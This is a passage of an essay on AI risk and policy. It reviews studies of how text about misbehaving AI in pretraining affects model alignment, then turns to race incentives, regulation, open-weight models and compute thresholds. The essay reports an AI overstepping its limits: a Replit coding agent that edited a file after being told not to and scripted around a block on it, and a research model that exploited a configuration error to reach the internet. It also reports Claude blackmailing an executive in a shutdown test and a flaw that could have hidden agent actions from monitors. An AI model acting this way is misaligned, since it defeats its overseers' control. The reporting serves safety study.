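The researchers trained four models. The first was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web, and the second on the same text with nearly everything about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus documents that other language models had written. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the total and took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film plots. In each one, an AI system faces a tempting choice. The AI misbehaves in the documents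 given to one model, while in those given to the other it behaves well and the documents explain why.

The researchers scored the models on 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad action, so a model choosing at random would score about 50 per cent. The researchers averaged the scores over eight versions of the prompt, half of which listed the answers in reverse order.

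The added documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, which made them a better test of whether the effect generalises. Every model then went through the same post-training and took the test again. The researchers also tried adding the documents only near the end of pretraining. The table gives the misalignment scores. The post-training scores are for models given no special instructions about how to behave.

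| Text about AI in pretraining | Matched questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Matched questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misbehaving AI added in last 9% | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
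| Misbehaving AI added in last 1% | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Well-behaved AI added in last 9% | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Well-behaved AI added in last 1% | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Adding text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining had a much larger effect than adding text about misbehaving AI. It cut the score on matched questions from 45 to 9 per cent, and about three-fifths of that advantage over the ordinary model remained after post-training. Text about misbehaving AI raised the score by only 6 points, and did not raise it on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on this text throughout pretraining behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, but they have no firm explanation.

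The most worrying result came from adding the documents about misbehaving AI near the end of pretraining. This raised the score by 22 to 29 points, and about 40 per cent of the rise remained after post-training. So training a small model on descriptions of misbehaving AI can make it behave worse, at least on a multiple-choice test.

The test is simple, though. A model that picks the bad option from two sentences might not carry out a plan to deceive anyone, and these models were too weak to attempt one. Their post-training was also basic. OLMo 3, an ordinary open model of about the same size that was not trained on any of the study's documents, scored 15 per cent on the matched questions. Its more elaborate post-training may account for much of the difference, but it was also a more capable model.

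### How much of this could come from campaigners?

The study doesn't separate campaigners' essays from novels, news or research papers. The filter removed any document that mentioned OpenAI, large language models or HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and its most frequent triggers included "machine learning" and "neural networks". Removing these documents lowered the score from 45 to 31 per cent, but nobody knows which of them mattered. Most of the ordinary text came from a collection released in 2024. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the paid video campaigns came later, so they can't have caused the ordinary model's score.

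The added text made up one per cent of the training text, which is about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 50,000 books. Spread throughout training, it had no effect on answers to the textbook questions. The late additions needed only about a tenth as much text, but in the most harmful version that text made up half of what the model trained on in the final stretch. An essay on a website won't be that prominent in training unless a developer makes it so. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", calls anything the group writes "a drop in the ocean" for this reason. The group has an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with these figures.

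Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction about kind AI systems, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it worked much less well than the article-like documents. One possible reason is that most of a novel is scenery and plot, while every sentence of an article can describe how AI behaves. If so, an essay predicting that AI will deceive its makers could have more effect per word than a film script. But the stories also covered different situations from the test, which may fully explain the result.

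### What have AI companies found?

OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a larger model and found much weaker effects. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, on 340 million tokens of the same documents. OpenAI then trained the model to solve math and coding problems, but left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the documents' effect.

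On the original multiple-choice questions, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI scored best and the one trained on text about misbehaving AI scored worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and OpenAI reports that the harmful effects tended to disappear after the reasoning training. In more realistic conversations, the two models usually did about equally well, and both did at least as well as one trained without the added documents. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI did better on a blackmail test, and the other did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the model acted on its own, such as impossible coding problems that tempt it to cheat, there was no significant difference on average.

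These results make it doubtful that descriptions of misaligned AI do much harm to larger models. OpenAI cautions that it may have used too little text, and it didn't test documents added throughout pretraining.

Anthropic has gone furthest in blaming AI misbehaviour on what people write. In an earlier experiment, Claude had control of a fictional company's email and discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Some versions of the test produced blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*. The newspaper took this to mean that accounts of AI as an existential risk could provoke extreme behaviour in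 models. But the technical report, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), says that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, and it doesn't test extinction warnings.

The evidence that science fiction makes AI systems behave worse is also indirect. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that it was falling back on general patterns for AI characters. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

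This is good evidence that positive text helps, but it doesn't prove that negative text caused the problem. Training on text other than stories about AI also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and gets thoughtful advice, misbehaviour on a set of similar tests fell from 22 per cent almost to zero. To establish the cause, someone would have to remove the science fiction from the training data, train the model again and see whether the blackmail stopped.

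### Does post-training wash it out?

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who later put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, doubted in 2025 that writing about future misalignment had a substantial effect. Replying to nostalgebraist, he agreed that such writing would influence a base model, but said post-training was so much more powerful that this influence would be "massively swamped".

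Anthropic's later explanation of the blackmail shows where this reasoning might fail. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with almost nothing about situations in which the model could send emails or use other tools. In those situations, the patterns from pretraining seem to have returned. Hubinger may therefore be right only about situations that post-training covers, and a superintelligent system would probably face many that nobody had thought to include.

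AI Futures Project replies that pretraining will matter less as companies train models more heavily to complete difficult tasks. It also thinks this kind of training is the more likely source of danger, because a model rewarded for success can learn to get around rules that stand in its way. Its example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after users told it not to, then wrote a separate script to bypass a block on the file. If this view is right, a model could become dangerous even if its training text never mentioned dangerous AI, and avoiding the subject would only make people slower to notice the problem.

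### Write less, or change the training data?

Writing less about AI catastrophe would be a poor remedy even if the effect were large, because it would leave decades of science fiction online and would work only if nearly everyone took part. A developer can act alone by changing its training data. In the controlled study, adding text about well-behaved AI to about 1 per cent of the training data improved behaviour far more than removing nearly all text about AI, though it lowered average performance on tests of ability by 2 to 4 points.

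Adding filtering to the positive text brought little benefit. After post-training, the model with both scored 16 per cent on the matched questions, compared with 13 per cent for positive text alone. Tice and colleagues still see a use for narrow filters, for example to remove detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help the model detect when someone is watching.

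In the same discussion as Hubinger, janus argued that a safety method is brittle if it depends on keeping a model ignorant of certain ideas, because the model will probably encounter them eventually. As an example, janus cited Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Developers who punish a later model for mentioning Sydney may just teach it to hide what it knows. In janus's view, it would be better to train the model to discuss Sydney openly and explain how the two differ.

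Some newer methods follow a similar principle. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a step before the usual alignment training, in which they trained models on documents discussing how the models should behave. They found that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on those documents.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of misbehaving AI as a safety measure. Their documents explained that AI systems give harmful advice only in a special research mode and behave well everywhere else. The researchers then trained a 120-billion-parameter model on harmful advice labelled with that mode. Outside the mode, it gave harmful advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model trained with the label but not the documents. So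 text about bad AI behaviour can make a model safer if it also explains when and why the behaviour occurs. But the method didn't work reliably on models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and simply telling the model during training to give harmful advice worked better.

Developers therefore have a better reason to change their training data than campaigners have to stop writing. Researchers who publish many transcripts of a named model misbehaving have more reason for restraint than campaigners do, since a later version of the model may share its name. They could still publish their findings and ask AI companies to leave the transcripts out of training.

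## Do economic incentives make restraint impossible?

A developer can change its training data without losing customers, but slowing down is much more expensive. The claim that limits on AI development cannot hold depends heavily on that expense. A company that keeps training better models can take customers from rivals that stop and avoid losing its own to rivals that don't. Continuing looks better whatever its rivals do, so every company continues, even if all of them would prefer a slower race.

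The philosopher Tim Juvshik described this as a free-rider problem in an article about the six-month pause that researchers requested in 2023. Everyone in a city may want a subway, but each resident does best if the others pay for it. Similarly, a company that keeps training while others pause gets ahead of them and still benefits from any safety their caution brings. Juvshik concludes that good intentions won't be enough and that limits need enforcement.

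### How much money is at stake?

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 1,368 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. In the third quarter it rose another 47 per cent, to $16.96 billion. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). On 18 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' stock options. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, a third above the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

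Amodei had called for slower progress two months before the sale. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said the company was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

An AI company that stops improving its models can lose its business quickly. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

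By the end of September, Anthropic had also committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It must pay $69.8 billion of that within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the share sale, so it could afford to slow down for some months. Slowing down for several years would be much harder, because the company can probably meet the later payments only if revenue keeps growing.

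Shareholders have less power to force faster development than these sums suggest. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The seven founders together control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors.

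So the founders could slow down, but they may not want to do it alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better AI. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It would be hard to show that he had broken that promise, because Anthropic itself decides when it is confident that a system is safe.

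### A worked example

Whether economic incentives force AI companies to race depends on how much the companies think they could lose in a disaster. The following example uses made-up numbers to illustrate this.

Two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2, but there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which each loses C. If both race, each gets 5, and the chance of disaster rises to 14 per cent. The table shows one developer's average payoff after subtracting the expected loss from disaster. The other developer faces the same choices.

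| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | 2 − 0.10C |
| **Race** | 10 − 0.10C | 5 − 0.14C |

If the other developer holds back, racing is better when:

10 − 0.10C > 6, which means C < 40.

If the other developer races, racing is better when:

5 − 0.14C > 2 − 0.10C, which means 0.04C < 3, or C < 75.

When C is below 40, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 5 − 0.14C each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation people have in mind when they say incentives force a race.

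When C is between 40 and 75, each developer prefers to do what the other does. This is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. If C is 50, for example, a developer gets 6 when both hold back and 5 when it races alone. If its rival races, it gets −3 by holding back and −2 by racing too. Two developers that trust each other can therefore both hold back, since neither gains by racing. Without that trust, they will both race and end up worse off.

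The amount of trust they need depends on C. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it should hold back too when:

p > (3 − 0.04C) / (0.06C − 1).

It needs to be at least 71 per cent sure that its rival will hold back when C is 45, 50 per cent sure when C is 50, and 23 per cent sure when C is 60. When C is above 75, holding back is better even if the rival is certain to race.

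So whether incentives force a race depends partly on what the companies believe. A loss threshold of 75 is only about 12 times what each developer earns when both hold back, and anyone who takes extinction seriously would put the loss far higher. Yet Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, works for a company that is still racing.

One explanation is that a company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so other people would bear most of the damage in a catastrophe. Directors who consider only the shareholders' money will therefore use a much smaller C than the public would.

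A company may also think it adds little danger by joining a race that is already under way. In the example, joining raises the chance of disaster by 4 percentage points. If it raised the chance by only 1 point, the upper threshold would be 300 instead of 75. A company that thinks it is careful enough to make disaster less likely by joining should always race if its rival is racing, and the more it fears disaster, the stronger its reason to race. AI companies reason this way when they argue that a less careful rival would take their place. But even such a company would do better if both held back.

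### What does a fuller model show?

The best-known formal model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from reckless to completely safe. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care wins. The chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was.

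The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team with zero enmity doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster, while a team with an enmity of one thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. With zero enmity, every team is completely careful. More enmity makes disaster more likely. Adding teams can too, especially when cutting corners helps a team more than skill does.

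A surprising result is that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that taking a little less care would put it in front, and the leader then has reason to take less care too. This seems to conflict with the stag hunt, where developers hold back more easily when they know more about each other.

However, the two results concern different information. Knowing how capable a rival's model is can tempt a company to cut corners on safety, whereas knowing that the rival is keeping its safety promises makes it less risky for the company to keep its own. Outside evaluators would therefore help most if they reported whether a company was following its safety rules but kept its unreleased capabilities secret. Rivals would still learn about capabilities from each new release, which shows them roughly how far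 ahead or behind they are.

### What did the companies do in 2026?

OpenAI is the best evidence that a company will sometimes slow down alone. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it found preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The extra security caused significant costs and delays, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

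OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks at a commercially awkward time. Its revenue had grown by only 18 per cent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, according to a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Some investors were disappointed that OpenAI was growing much more slowly than Anthropic. According to the same report, people online suspected that AI companies might blame safety when a training run is simply going badly, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

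The August pause doesn't prove that a company will slow down for every danger. OpenAI's own agents had just attacked another business, so OpenAI had legal and reputational reasons to stop. It would have had fewer such reasons if the danger had been more distant.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, bringing the total for the two pauses to 25 days.

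Releases did not obviously slow that autumn. By late October, Mowshowitz was listing the quality of Astra, the model that had helped prompt the August pause, among the reasons for Anthropic's difficult third quarter. But the autumn's releases are a poor test of whether the pause slowed progress, because Altman had said in August that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

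The promise to admit outside evaluators spread more easily, probably because admitting them costs a company much less than delaying a model. After Anthropic and OpenAI made this promise, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the idea, according to The Indian Express. Such evaluators can find serious problems. In October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this.

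Mark Zuckerberg supported independent evaluators too, although he opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that people won't want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for harm their systems cause (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He thinks companies already have an incentive to hold back when safety requires it, and he cites Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model.

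The risk of losing customers could plausibly restrain a company when an unsafe product hurts the people who buy it. This is less plausible when the harm falls on strangers, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because customers have less reason to leave. Liability can partly make up for this, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

### Could competitors agree to slow down?

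Companies in a stag hunt would benefit from an agreement to hold back, but competition law makes such an agreement legally risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree to delay better products, their customers lose some of the benefits of competition, much as they would under a cartel.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI companies to slow down from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

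Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on technology to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The agreement held back technology that would have made people safer.

Companies can still slow down individually, and they have more freedom to share safety research than to set a joint limit on training. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful coordination would be "legally challenging" and require government support. Competition law is an obstacle to a private pact but not to regulation, because Congress could exempt a supervised agreement or impose the limit itself. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, supports tougher scrutiny of dangerous capabilities but warned that "protecting a company's commercial advantage is not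 a 'safety goal'". That is a good reason not to let the largest companies write the terms.

### Can laws change the incentives?

The main reply to the argument from incentives is that laws can change them. In the worked example, a fine of more than 4 for racing would make holding back the better choice even for a developer that thought disaster was impossible. If the authorities caught only half of those who raced, the fine would have to be more than 8. Making companies liable for damage would instead increase the part of C they pay. Karpf points out that regulations shape market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. OpenAI has itself asked for mandatory national rules on independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reporting, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough.

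In Alaska's halibut fishery, binding rules ended a race that no competitor could end alone. Before 1995, regulators limited the total catch but not each boat's share, so boats raced to catch as much as they could before the fleet reached the limit. By the early 1990s, the season in the main fishing grounds had shrunk to a few openings of about 24 hours a year. Crews went out in dangerous weather because a captain who stayed in port lost fish to the others. In 1995 the government gave boat owners individual shares of the catch, which they could use at any time during the season. The season grew to about eight months, and fishing became safer.

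The old limit on the total catch was also binding, but it encouraged the race because it didn't limit each boat's catch. A badly designed AI rule could make a race worse in the same way. The government also gave the shares to existing owners, so newcomers had to buy shares to enter the fishery. Sacks accuses AI companies of seeking this sort of advantage. Halibut is also easier to regulate than AI, because officials can weigh the fish when a boat lands.

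### The Hoover Institution's objections

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, argues that governments can't do much to restrain the development of frontier AI. Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, accepts that they can regulate how people use AI, for instance in hiring or medicine. He sees three obstacles to limiting the development of more capable systems:

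- **Verification.** Nuclear weapons require facilities and materials that inspectors can find, whereas a trained model is a file that people can copy in seconds. From the outside, training one can look like weather forecasting.
- **Self-interest.** Countries tend to break agreements once compliance becomes expensive, and AI offers military as well as economic advantages.
- **Beneficial applications.** Restraining AI means giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, so too many people would oppose the limits for any government to keep them.

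The self-interest argument is mainly about rivalry between states, but Koonin also doubts that a government can control companies at home. Some people want officials to supervise AI companies as they supervise banks. Koonin replies that banks can't escape supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while an AI company could escape it by moving abroad, spreading out its operations or releasing its models openly.

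This argument is more convincing for a small laboratory than for Anthropic, which has nearly $900 billion of commitments and sells its shares on an American exchange. Koonin writes that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account", but nobody can train a frontier model that cheaply. Anthropic's prospectus also describes a physical bottleneck of the kind Koonin says AI lacks. Most of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. American law could therefore change the incentives of the leading American companies, though Koonin is right that it wouldn't bind their foreign rivals.

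His point about beneficial applications is harder to answer. If AI development slowed down, hospitals could keep the AI tools they have, but patients would wait longer for better ones, and some would die in the meantime. Amodei, who still wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Voters may also accept a slowdown despite this harm. Koonin wrote in June that public resistance was overwhelmingly about how companies use AI rather than about frontier development, but by September most Americans were telling pollsters that AI development itself should slow down. Telling a pollster this is easier than continuing to support a limit while it delays a promising treatment.

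Koonin would rather prepare for capable AI than try to prevent it. He wants the United States to keep its lead, protect critical infrastructure and fund research into how neural networks work. He also supports narrow international agreements, such as one against using AI to design biological weapons. At home, he would require frontier developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to inspect. He sees merit in letting supervisors require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis. They could use that power to delay a dangerous model, so even his programme leaves room for a mild restriction on development.

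## Does widespread access put AI beyond control?

To delay a dangerous model, a supervisor must find the people building it and have power over them. Koonin doubts that governments could do this. Other critics object that the technology is already widely available.

People can already download capable models, and nobody can take back the copies. Knowledge of how to build such models is spreading too. But training the next frontier model still takes an enormous amount of compute, which few organisations can afford, so most people who can run a downloaded model couldn't train a better one.

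### Models that people can already download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and pass on copies. Britain's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

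Open-weight models let businesses keep their data private, adapt the model, pay less and rely on a model that no supplier can withdraw. Many of the most popular ones are Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by March 2026, according to Technically's *What's going on with open weight models*, and Chinese models now handle most of the text on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. American companies use them too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service.

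The danger an open-weight model adds depends partly on how far it trails the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

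The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on an index of cyber ability, between two OpenAI models released in March and April. The table also includes earlier estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Date | Ability measured | Lag |
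|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| The Decoder | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

These figures may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. AI companies may also have stronger unreleased models.

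A model that is half a year behind can still do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but hadn't yet delivered to users.

So restrictions come too late for the models that people already have. Most proposals for a pause accept this. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) proposes letting people keep using existing models and limiting only the training of more powerful ones. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. He thinks governments must act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because afterwards they could never verify that its developer had deleted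 every copy.

### Who can build the next one?

The basic methods, including the transformer, are public, and many developers of open-weight models describe how they trained them. Barnett argues that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, but no government can erase what other researchers already know.

Compute is much scarcer than knowledge. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that developing a leading model costs billions of dollars and that only five companies have been able to spend that much. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

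Training also takes far more hardware than running the finished model. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a single cluster of a few chips. A small business that could never train such a model could therefore run one if the developer released the weights or a thief leaked them.

It also costs less to follow the leaders than to be first. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, yet China's Moonshot is only about three months behind on Raschka's measure. Whether open-weight developers can stay this close depends more on economics than on ability, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), since somebody has to keep paying to train models that are then given away.

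### The cost of using AI and the cost of training it

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. This may be because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

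This is the cost of using a model, which matters for misuse because a criminal can afford many more attempts when each one costs less. But we can infer little from it about who can build a model, just as we can infer little from a fall in train fares about the cost of building a railway.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Better algorithms account for some of the fall, and better training data may account for most of it.

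Other estimates vary just as widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the improvement at about 3-fold or 4-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Barnett's institute, MIRI, finds between 16-fold and 60-fold. The estimates differ partly because the best-known 3-fold figure covers only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, while MIRI studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. MIRI also looked at how much computing power developers needed to match a capability that someone else had already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

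### Why a fixed compute threshold erodes

Many proposed restrictions use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. As training gets more efficient, developers can train more capable models without crossing it.

Suppose a law bans training runs that use more than an amount of compute C, and that a dangerous capability would take R times as much with today's methods. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, then after t years the capability needs:

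RC / gᵗ

This falls to C when gᵗ = R, which means:

t = ln(R) / ln(g)

If the capability needs 100 times the threshold and efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the ban keeps it out of reach for ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years. The table gives the delay for other values.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Needs 10 times the threshold | Needs 100 times | Needs 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
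| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 50-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A fixed threshold therefore only delays access to the capability. To keep it out of reach for longer, the government would have to divide the threshold by g every year, and this soon becomes intrusive. The largest training runs have probably already exceeded 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that were the threshold, reaching it would take about 95,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, running for a month at roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each. After five years of 3-fold gains, the threshold would have to fall to what about 400 of these chips can do in a month, and after five years of 10-fold gains, to what a single chip can do. Inspectors couldn't watch every office with a powerful computer the way they could watch a few giant data centres.

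Some laws already allow for this. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it lets the European Commission change that number as algorithms and hardware improve. Companies whose models exceed the threshold have duties such as testing and reporting, so lowering it would extend those duties to more companies. Lowering a threshold for a ban would be much harder, because each cut would outlaw work that had been legal.

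Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between the two is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". For example, a model can become more capable by spending longer on each answer, which adds nothing to its training compute. Barnett replies that if this takes a lot of compute, it may be practical only in large clusters that governments would already be monitoring.

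### Would a limit slow its own erosion?

The formula may be wrong to assume that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate under a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains are much smaller when models are trained with less compute. It compared modern transformers with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the transformer would need more than 20,000 times less.

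Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore have come from using a few good ideas at ever larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the improvement would have looked much smaller if compute had not grown. If that is right, a ban on larger training runs would also slow the efficiency gains that weaken it, and so would stay effective for longer than the table suggests.

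That is encouraging for supporters of a ban, but the evidence is limited. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the largest figure depends on the trend continuing over a further 100,000-fold increase in operations. Better data could also keep improving models under a ban. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute. And if AI systems learn to do AI research, they might find ways to save compute that people have missed.

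Barnett concludes that a limit lasting more than a few months would probably need restrictions on research as well. Governments might have to track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This is a far more serious demand than inspecting data centres, and many people who would accept a compute threshold would reject it.

### Copying a model and spreading out its training

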